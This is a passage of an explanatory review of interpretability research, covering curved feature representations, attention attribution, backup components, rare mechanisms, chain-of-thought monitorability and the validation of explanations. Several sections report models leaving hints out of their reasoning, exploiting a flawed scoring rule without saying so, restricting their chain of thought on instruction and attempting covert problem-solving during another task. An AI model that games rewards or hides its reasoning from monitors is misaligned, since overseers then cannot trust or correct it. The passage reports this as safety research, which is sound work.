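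This mechanism also uses circles, but different ones. 28 neurons in layer 18 compute the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 2 encodes whether the sum is even, and the one with period 10 encodes its final digit. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas doing the same to all the other neurons in that layer only cut it to 86%.

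The finding explains some of the model's mistakes. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. On the questions it got wrong, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens. Their results are compatible with the earlier study, because that study changed the day at a point before the model had done the sum.

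In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a more elaborate curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters the current line contains to predict the next line break. In one prompt, each line had room for 50 characters. The current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten including its space and full stop, so Claude had to start a new line. The researchers found that Claude represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions of the residual stream.

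To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very large activations, and with smaller ones it would confuse neighbouring counts. A curve avoids this and also makes it easy to compare two counts. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width. The match is best when the line is almost full, and the heads then attend strongly to the previous line break. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

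A linear probe could have misled the researchers here, because it predicted the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 out of 1, although the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. Their dictionary of features was more informative, since it contained ten features that each covered a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar features in open models, but reports that automatic descriptions of them often miss their role in counting.

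A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can preserve a curve in a model's activations and still make it hard to recognise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with curves for days, years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE could capture a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with a different feature for each stretch. The SAEs they tested fell in between. All of them explained more than 85% of the variance, but they scattered each curve over more features than necessary, with overlapping ranges.

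There are many equally good ways to divide up a curve, which may be one reason different teams get different maps of the same model. Amplifying a single feature also often works poorly, possibly because the change pushes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped features by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. They recovered several known curves and found a new one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, they consider regrouping an unreliable workaround until someone builds tools that look for curves directly.

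In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that most existing methods can adapt to curved features if the features still follow two rules: they combine by addition, and scaling a feature changes only its intensity. For example, a circular feature can follow both rules if its angle represents the day and its distance from the centre represents the intensity. Olah wrote that researchers would have to start over if features broke these rules.

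### Information coded by size

Small recurrent networks can break the rule that a vector's direction, not its size, determines what it represents. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a list of up to nine symbols and repeat it. The smallest networks marked each symbol's place in the list by the size of its vector.

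For a simplified version, let symbol A be the arrow (1, 0) and B the arrow (0, 1). The network stores a list of two symbols by adding the first arrow at full size and the second at a tenth of its size:

| List | Activation |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The larger entry gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's arrow leaves a small one, which gives the second. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each layer has to be removed before the next can be read.

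No linear probe can read the second symbol in this example. The four points lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it (A, B, A, B), so no cut-off separates the As from the Bs. A sparse autoencoder could also miss the second symbol without anyone noticing, because if the four lists are equally common, it could explain 99% of the variance by recovering only the first.

The researchers tested their account by trying to change symbols in a stored list. In networks with 48 or 64 entries, linear edits, which assume a separate set of directions for each position, almost never worked. Onion edits, which change a symbol at the right size, worked 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. In a network with 1,024 entries, linear edits worked every time, though onion edits usually worked too.

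This suggests that networks may tend to use separate directions when they have enough space. A language model's residual stream has far more entries than the smallest of these networks, but it also has far more to store. The experiment is therefore a good reason to look for coding by size in language models, but it isn't evidence that they use it.

### Where attention looks

The first attribution graphs deliberately took attention patterns as given, so they left out how the model computes those patterns. For some prompts, this omits the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, which showed that Claude had copied the name but not how it had chosen which word to copy.

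Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a partial solution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query from one token and a key from another. If features make up the activations at both tokens, the score is a sum over pairs of features, apart from constant terms and reconstruction errors:

score = sum of (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × weight between them).

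Suppose a model has to choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. At the position where it must answer, a feature for "answer needed" has strength 2. At 1945, a feature for "correct answer" has strength 3, and the weight between the two features is 0.5. Together they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score for 1945. If the other two options score 0 and the attention head can attend only to these three, the softmax gives 1945 about 91% of the head's attention.

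The strengths are made up, but Kamath and colleagues did find "correct answer" features that drew attention to the right option on this question. They confirmed the mechanism by weakening these features on the right option and adding them to wrong ones. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle signal from "Sally", Claude suggested generic names for an aunt.

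The solution is partial because a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. If 1865 also scored 3 in the example, the share for 1945 would drop to 49%, although its own score had not changed. To explain the pattern, researchers need to know why the other tokens scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way of finding the important reasons. Their method also uses SAEs instead of transcoders at every layer, which brings back an older problem, that the links through the MLP blocks are not linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

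Other researchers are also trying to explain why a model attends to a particular token. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a way to identify the signals between tokens that cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds readable components that queries and keys share, but still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. In June 2026, *DifFRACT* extended circuit tracing to an image generator, but it again treated attention patterns as constants and left explaining them to future work.

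### Work shared by many components

Researchers make circuits readable by leaving out components with small effects, but many small effects can add up to a large one. Suppose one neuron adds 1 point to the score for "Austin" and 200 others add 0.02 points each. Together, the 200 neurons supply 4 of the 5 points, but a cut-off of 0.1 points would remove all of them.

Claude counts characters by combining the outputs of several attention heads. Five heads in the first layer produce a fairly good count, with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise the R² to 0.97. Each first-layer head writes almost along a straight line, and the curve that represents the count appears only when the model adds their outputs together. The heads that detect the end of a line also depend on each other. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, and the model can distinguish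 these cases only by combining that head with others. A researcher who studied that head alone would find its output confusing.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a step in GPT-2 that uses more than 40 attention heads. After further training that encouraged the model to use fewer attention links, the same step used only five. On average, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the measured effect in the retrained model. This is encouraging for developers willing to retrain a model, but the retrained model's simpler circuit may not show how the original worked.

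Computation in superposition would be harder to untangle, because a single neuron would contribute to several unrelated calculations. Suppose a neuron counts how many of the words "new", "York", "ice" and "cream" are present, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 for both "New York" and "ice cream". A later neuron adds this output to a signal for "new", subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it responds to "New York" but not to "ice cream". The shared neuron can help recognise both phrases as long as their words rarely mix, because "new ice" would also activate the later neuron.

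An accurate description of the shared neuron, "at least two of these four words", would puzzle anyone who didn't know how later neurons use it. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to calculate absolute values and found that the models learned to share neurons between inputs when the inputs were rarely active. It is uncertain whether language models do this. Cammarata found that most neuron poles have one main function, which is evidence against it. But descriptions of a pole's function are most reliable for strong activations, and any sharing could occur in the weak ones.

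### Backup components

Ablation, or switching off a component, can mislead researchers about what the component does if other components compensate. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer. When researchers switch it off, other components contribute 3 points more. The score falls by only 1 point, so the head looks a quarter as important as it was.

In an early example from GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copied the right name to the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". When researchers switched these heads off, other heads did much of the copying instead.

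*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 points of the lost score. Slightly more than half of that came from increased contributions by other heads and MLP layers. The remainder came from heads that normally suppress the word the model is about to write, and from the final rescaling. A smaller model, Pythia-410M, also compensated when its heads kept working with less precise weights, so the effect isn't limited to removing heads.

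Claude 3.5 Haiku may have backup heads too. To change its answer in the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter features in roughly 3–10% of the heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they kept the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed. They suspected that heads in later layers had been compensating, but left a proper study of this to future work.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that when one component fails, its "backup" components mostly keep doing what they always do, although their name suggests that they do nothing until then. The researchers studied four open models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values instead of only switching them off.

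They measured each change with a number λ. At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1, it has the value it would have for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At λ = 0, it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which is true. They found that another component's contribution to the right verdict approximately follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

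Here, "own" and γ (gamma) are fixed numbers for each component, though "own" can differ between true and false statements. Suppose the main neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, and that another neuron has own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Main neuron's value | λ | Other neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (normal) | 1 | −2 |
| 4 (halfway) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (false statement) | −1 | 4 |

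The other neuron follows the same rule throughout. It normally contributes −2, against the right verdict, but contributes 1 when the main signal disappears, so it looks like a backup that has just switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a true backup, because it tests only one value of λ. It may also move λ further than intended. In this example, setting the main neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which is beyond its value for the false statement.

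Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at values between them fairly well. The study chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different. It covered one kind of task in the four models, though seven of the ten heads it tested in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit were also counterweights.

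If this explanation holds more widely, backups are easier to explain than they seemed, but researchers could still overlook them because a counterweight appears to do nothing useful in a normal run, or even to make the answer worse. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a practical way to find backup heads by removing the main heads first and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In 11 of 12 tests, this measure correlated positively with each head's contribution to the repair.

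### Mechanisms that almost never run

Some otherwise ordinary mechanisms may be hard to find because they are rarely active. If a mechanism is active on one token in 100 million, a dictionary's training set of 10 billion tokens will contain about 100 examples of it. The 8 billion activations used to train Anthropic's 2023 SAEs would have contained about 80, and the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs would have contained about five.

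Even 100 examples may not be enough, because training an SAE reduces its average error. A dictionary entry for this mechanism would improve the reconstruction of only one token in 100 million, so training favours more common features. The usual checks could also miss the feature. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as "alive" if it was active at least once in 10 million tokens, and a feature this rare would have only about a one in ten chance of meeting that threshold.

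Olah argued that such features exist in an informal note in Anthropic's 2024 update, comparing them to dark matter. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such details, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE contained. That would be at least 1.3 billion, close to Amodei's later figure.

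This evidence is indirect, because Claude's knowledge of a coffee shop doesn't prove that it has a feature for that shop. It might combine more general features for the street, the neighbourhood and the type of business. Olah also pointed out that rarity makes a feature less important. The exception would be a rare mechanism with serious consequences, such as one that makes a model behave harmfully after a particular phrase. If that phrase never appears in the dictionary's training data, the dictionary has no examples of the mechanism to learn from.

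Researchers are more likely to find a rare mechanism if they know what kind of text to search, as O'Neill and colleagues did with medical text. If a mechanism runs 10,000 times as often in a specialised collection, a million tokens from that collection will contain as many examples as 10 billion ordinary ones. Studying neurons avoids training a dictionary, since the weights contain the mechanism whether or not it is active. But people usually describe a neuron from texts that activate it, so their description of a neuron with one common function and one very rare one could easily be incomplete.

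### The case for a small remainder

Many of these mechanisms became understandable once researchers studied them closely. Gurnee and colleagues found the counting mechanism strikingly clear, and Feucht and colleagues traced most of one layer's computation for addition to 28 neurons. Attention in the Aunt Sally prompt depended on features that a person can name. In an earlier study, researchers had judged self-repair too noisy for a single explanation, but much of it fit a straight line in Ahmad and colleagues' tests.

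Researchers also relied heavily on linear methods to find and test these shapes. Engels and colleagues discovered circles by grouping features from ordinary SAEs, and Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through the ten counting features. Once researchers knew which few dimensions contained a curve, they could change the model's answer with simple patching. If most of what the tools miss is like this, researchers could explain much of it with more time and better ways of grouping features.

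However, these successes are not a random sample. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that even tiny language models can do, and they suggest that the mechanism may have been so clear because the model does the task so well. Even so, their first attempts with probes and patching made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The argument is even weaker for rare mechanisms, since success with common tasks is weak evidence about behaviour that hardly appears in any data.

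Days, months and character counts correspond to numbers, so researchers can guess what shape to look for. Most concepts have no such numbers to guide the search. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more multidimensional features they could interpret. There may be few of them, most may have more than two dimensions, or the search may have missed them.

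## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called the chain of thought, without tools such as probes or feature dictionaries. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring it for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. The more of its reasoning a model has to write down, the more people can learn from the text without understanding the model's internals. If a model could do all its reasoning silently, the text might tell them very little.

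### Why long calculations have had to pass through text

Inside a transformer, information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. If the model works something out in layer 60, layer 20 cannot use it, either at that token or at any later one. The result can reach the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which enters at layer 1 on the next run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this argument, which other researchers had made informally.

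Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. The model has to square a number 1,000 times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some very large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, and there is no known shortcut without knowing the divisor's factors. The model can therefore do at most 100 squarings before it has to write something down. It then starts again at layer 1 with the written result, so the task takes at least ten passes through the layers. In practice it would take more, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, too few to hold a very large number.

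The model also works on many tokens in parallel. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 100 layers do 100,000 pieces of work before the model writes anything, though no chain of dependent steps is longer than 100. Working in parallel helps a great deal when a task can be split up. To add 1,024 numbers, the model could add 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of results, and so on, completing 1,023 additions in ten rounds. It doesn't help with the squarings, because they can't be done in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as a more practical example. If some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, there are planning problems that no computation with only a few sequential steps can solve.

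Layers are a crude unit, since attention involves much more arithmetic than a single addition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers takes two steps by this count, because the two pairs can be added at the same time. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of such operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with T tokens of text, they calculated an upper bound of

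11,322 + 20 × log₂ T.

This comes to 11,662 steps at the maximum length. Doubling the amount of text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt lets the model do much more computation in parallel but hardly any more in sequence. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, so the count is not comparable to a number of steps in human reasoning.

Models have usually needed written reasoning long before they reached any such limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models' scores with and without it. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

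| Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% |

The other two models showed the same pattern, except that writing improved their programming scores. Writing makes little difference on questions that mostly require knowledge, but it helps a great deal in mathematics. A school maths problem takes only a handful of steps, so the number of layers can't be what limited these models. They had not learned to do the steps without writing them down, and a model could learn this without more layers.

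### How far silent reasoning has come

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this ability with mathematics competition problems that the model must answer without any visible working. AISI expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results from before the model's release in September. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

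In December 2026, AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that take them about 6 minutes. The two sets of figures don't match exactly, but both show a jump of roughly seven to nine times. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying research report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

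AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the September estimate. If some of the problems, or close relatives of them, were in Astra's training data, the model may have recalled answers instead of working them out. The institute also had little time for testing. A model can pursue several approaches in parallel and may recognise the type of problem at once, while a person tries one approach after another, so a horizon of 30.9 minutes doesn't mean that Astra silently does what a person does in half an hour. The test covers only competition mathematics, where problems have short answers, so the result may not carry over to a task such as planning a software project.

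Greater depth probably explains little of the increase. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the computational depth of today's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, newer models mostly make better use of the depth they have.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the model before any further training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. The link makes sense because ordinary text often gives a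 result without the working. A model predicting what follows "17 × 23 =" scores better if it can arrive at 391 in a single run.

In the December LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. A correlation alone can't show how much perplexity matters, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger. But if the connection is causal, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. OpenAI accepts that silent ability is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

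### When the written account is wrong

The reasoning that a model does write down can also mislead people. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one that traced the model's steps from Dallas to Austin. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and used an attribution graph to see how it arrived at 95. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second shows that it ends in 5, the answer can only be 95.

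When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. The graph did not show this method. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever method gave the right token, so its explanation could differ from its computation without it lying.

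Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could be more reliable. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A when the remark was added, the remark had evidently influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

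In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the main reason for most of these answers.

### Why hard tasks still leave evidence

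Neither of these results shows that models can hide long reasoning. Following a hint takes almost no computation, and two-digit addition fits easily into a single run, so the model could do both without writing anything down. The argument from depth applies to work too long for a single run, where the text carries intermediate results and the model would do worse without it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) call monitoring this text imperfect but promising, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions might affect it.

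The argument from depth shows that the information has to pass through the text, but not that people can understand the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be readable mainly because models first learn to write by imitating people. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. They think reinforcement learning has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but that this could change if developers do much more of it.

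OpenAI tested this with mathematics problems that Astra could solve only with a long chain of thought, typically thousands of tokens. It asked the model to solve them covertly during an unrelated programming task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to the full record detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning within ordinary text. This is good evidence, though it comes from one kind of problem and from a monitor that had been told what kind of work to look for.

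AISI's tests also suggest that long reasoning reveals more than short reasoning. When the institute told Astra to restrict what it wrote in its chain of thought, the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning. People can generally understand its reasoning, although it is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more unclear phrases.

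Written reasoning therefore remains informative about tasks that a model can't do silently. As silent ability improves, there will be fewer such tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed written working to solve a problem that takes a student half an hour, but Astra can often solve it without any. A choice can also be harmful without being difficult. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

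### Models that reason in activations

All this assumes that a model must turn its results into tokens before it can use them in an earlier layer. Some newer designs remove that restriction:

- A looped transformer, also said to have recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token.
- A model with recurrent blocks passes a list of numbers from each token to the next within the same layer, so a chain of steps can grow with the length of the text.
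- In continuous latent reasoning, the model takes the activation at the end of one run and feeds it straight back in at the bottom, without choosing a token.

We can compare these with the 100-layer model from before. The table gives the longest possible chain of steps without readable text when the model processes 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 "thoughts" in the last case:

| Design | Longest silent chain, in layers |
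|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| All layers looped four times | 400 |
| Recurrent blocks | About 1,100 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | About 100,000 |

An ordinary model could also carry out 100,000 steps, but it would write 1,000 tokens along the way. A model with continuous latent reasoning might write none, in which case the argument that hard tasks require visible working would no longer hold. Looping weakens the argument much less, because a looped model still has to write a token after a fixed number of passes.

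Continuous latent reasoning is still mostly a research topic. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested a related method on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The method was faster than written reasoning, but on general reasoning tasks it only came close to matching it. Developers have less reason to adopt such methods while text works better.

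Looping is closer to wide use. Open models such as ByteDance's Ouro use it, and two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that Astra does too. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to TNW (2026), he also wrote that Astra seemed able to "solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head".

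OpenAI disputes the reporting. The company says that Astra's reasoning has not moved into a hidden layer, and that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones but was not intended to (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Pachocki told Kahn that OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, states that the model uses a small amount of recurrent depth, but that OpenAI doesn't blame it for the decline in monitorability. If the post is right, a mild form of reasoning in activations is already in wide use.

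The AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. Raschka's argument is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as hidden reasoning, but it doesn't account for AISI's result, because AISI measured what Astra can do with no written reasoning.

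Experiments with open models can separate the effect of looping from the effects of other changes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran two Ouro models on eight tasks with different numbers of loops. Adding loops left the chain of thought about the same length on most tasks. Between four and eight loops, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in how well a monitor could detect what the model was doing. Token count is evidently a poor measure of how much a chain of thought reveals.

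How much a new design hides also depends on whether people can read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound on its opaque serial depth. The bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read what the model passes from one round to the next, but only 1.1 times if people can. Readability matters for continuous latent reasoning too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the logit lens might turn the intermediate states of that reasoning back into words.

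## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a model is correct?

Even if a lens could turn a model's silent reasoning into words, researchers would still have to check whether the words were right. They have no known correct explanation of a large language model to compare against, so they can only test an explanation indirectly. Since 2025, several experiments have shown that wrong or empty explanations can easily pass the usual tests.

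### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. They found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. A scan covers thousands of spots, and they had not corrected for testing so many. If researchers test 10,000 spots and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 500 spots will pass even if none responds to the photographs.

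*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave the model random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the stray correlations, but a probe's success can have a different cause. A random network still gives the word "awful" the same embedding every time, so its activations contain some information about which words a sentence uses. To find out what training added, researchers have to compare the trained model with random versions of itself. They train the same probe on B random versions and calculate

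p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 out of 100 random versions match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01. The researchers ran this test, with 100 random versions, on three properties that people often probe for:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
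| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

For the places, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the location information the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings, before the layers did any processing.

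The first row shows that a probe's accuracy on reviews, reported without a comparison to random versions of the model, is poor evidence of anything the model has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random versions grew in later layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and several versions with random weights. They also included a control in which a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

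A language model described each of 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether tokens marked in other passages really activated that feature. The score is the chance that the judge rates a true example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The SAEs' reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and random models.

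The descriptions of the random networks' features can be correct. If a random network turns "Texas" into much the same list of numbers each time, an SAE can find the corresponding direction, and "the word Texas" describes it correctly. But the description reflects only the text, since the network has learned nothing about Texas.

Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish trained models from random ones by calculating how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. SAEs evidently find something in trained models that random ones lack, but the common scores don't measure it. The problem also depends on model size. For the smallest models, scores were lower for the random versions than for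 the trained ones, and Anthropic's 2023 study had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of its one-layer model.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Even on a trained model, an SAE's features depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs with the older penalty on total feature strength were more consistent between runs than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

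Dictionary size matters too, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding an arrow for one of ten colours to an arrow for one of ten shapes. All the arrows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. An SAE with 20 entries can learn the arrows themselves, while one with 100 entries can learn a feature for each combination, such as "red circle", which points halfway between "red" and "circle". Both reconstruct a red circle perfectly, but they pay different penalties (with λ = 0.1, as before):

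| Dictionary | Active features | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 entries | "red", "circle" | 1 and 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 entries | "red circle" | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Training therefore favours the combinations as soon as the dictionary is large enough to hold them, even if the model always handles colour and shape separately. The larger dictionary splits "circle" into ten features, each merged with a colour, and has no feature for circles in general.

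In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't identify a single true set of features in a language model. They trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of the first. Features from large SAEs often split into combinations of features from a smaller one, as "red circle" would split into "red" and "circle". They also moved features between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, and showed that the smaller SAEs can be incomplete.

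Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful and suggest choosing a size to suit the task. That is reasonable for tracing one behaviour. Having to choose a size is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count a model's concepts, or to conclude that a model lacks a concept because a dictionary has no feature for it. Another dictionary, or the same one retrained from a different random start, might have that feature.

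### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 of a million tokens. Its activation is 10 on 20 of them, all in legal contracts, and 1 on the other 980, all in numbered lists on other subjects. People usually label a feature from its top examples, and anyone who labels this one from its top 20 will call it "legal contracts". That label leaves out 98% of the tokens that activate the feature and 83% of its total activation.

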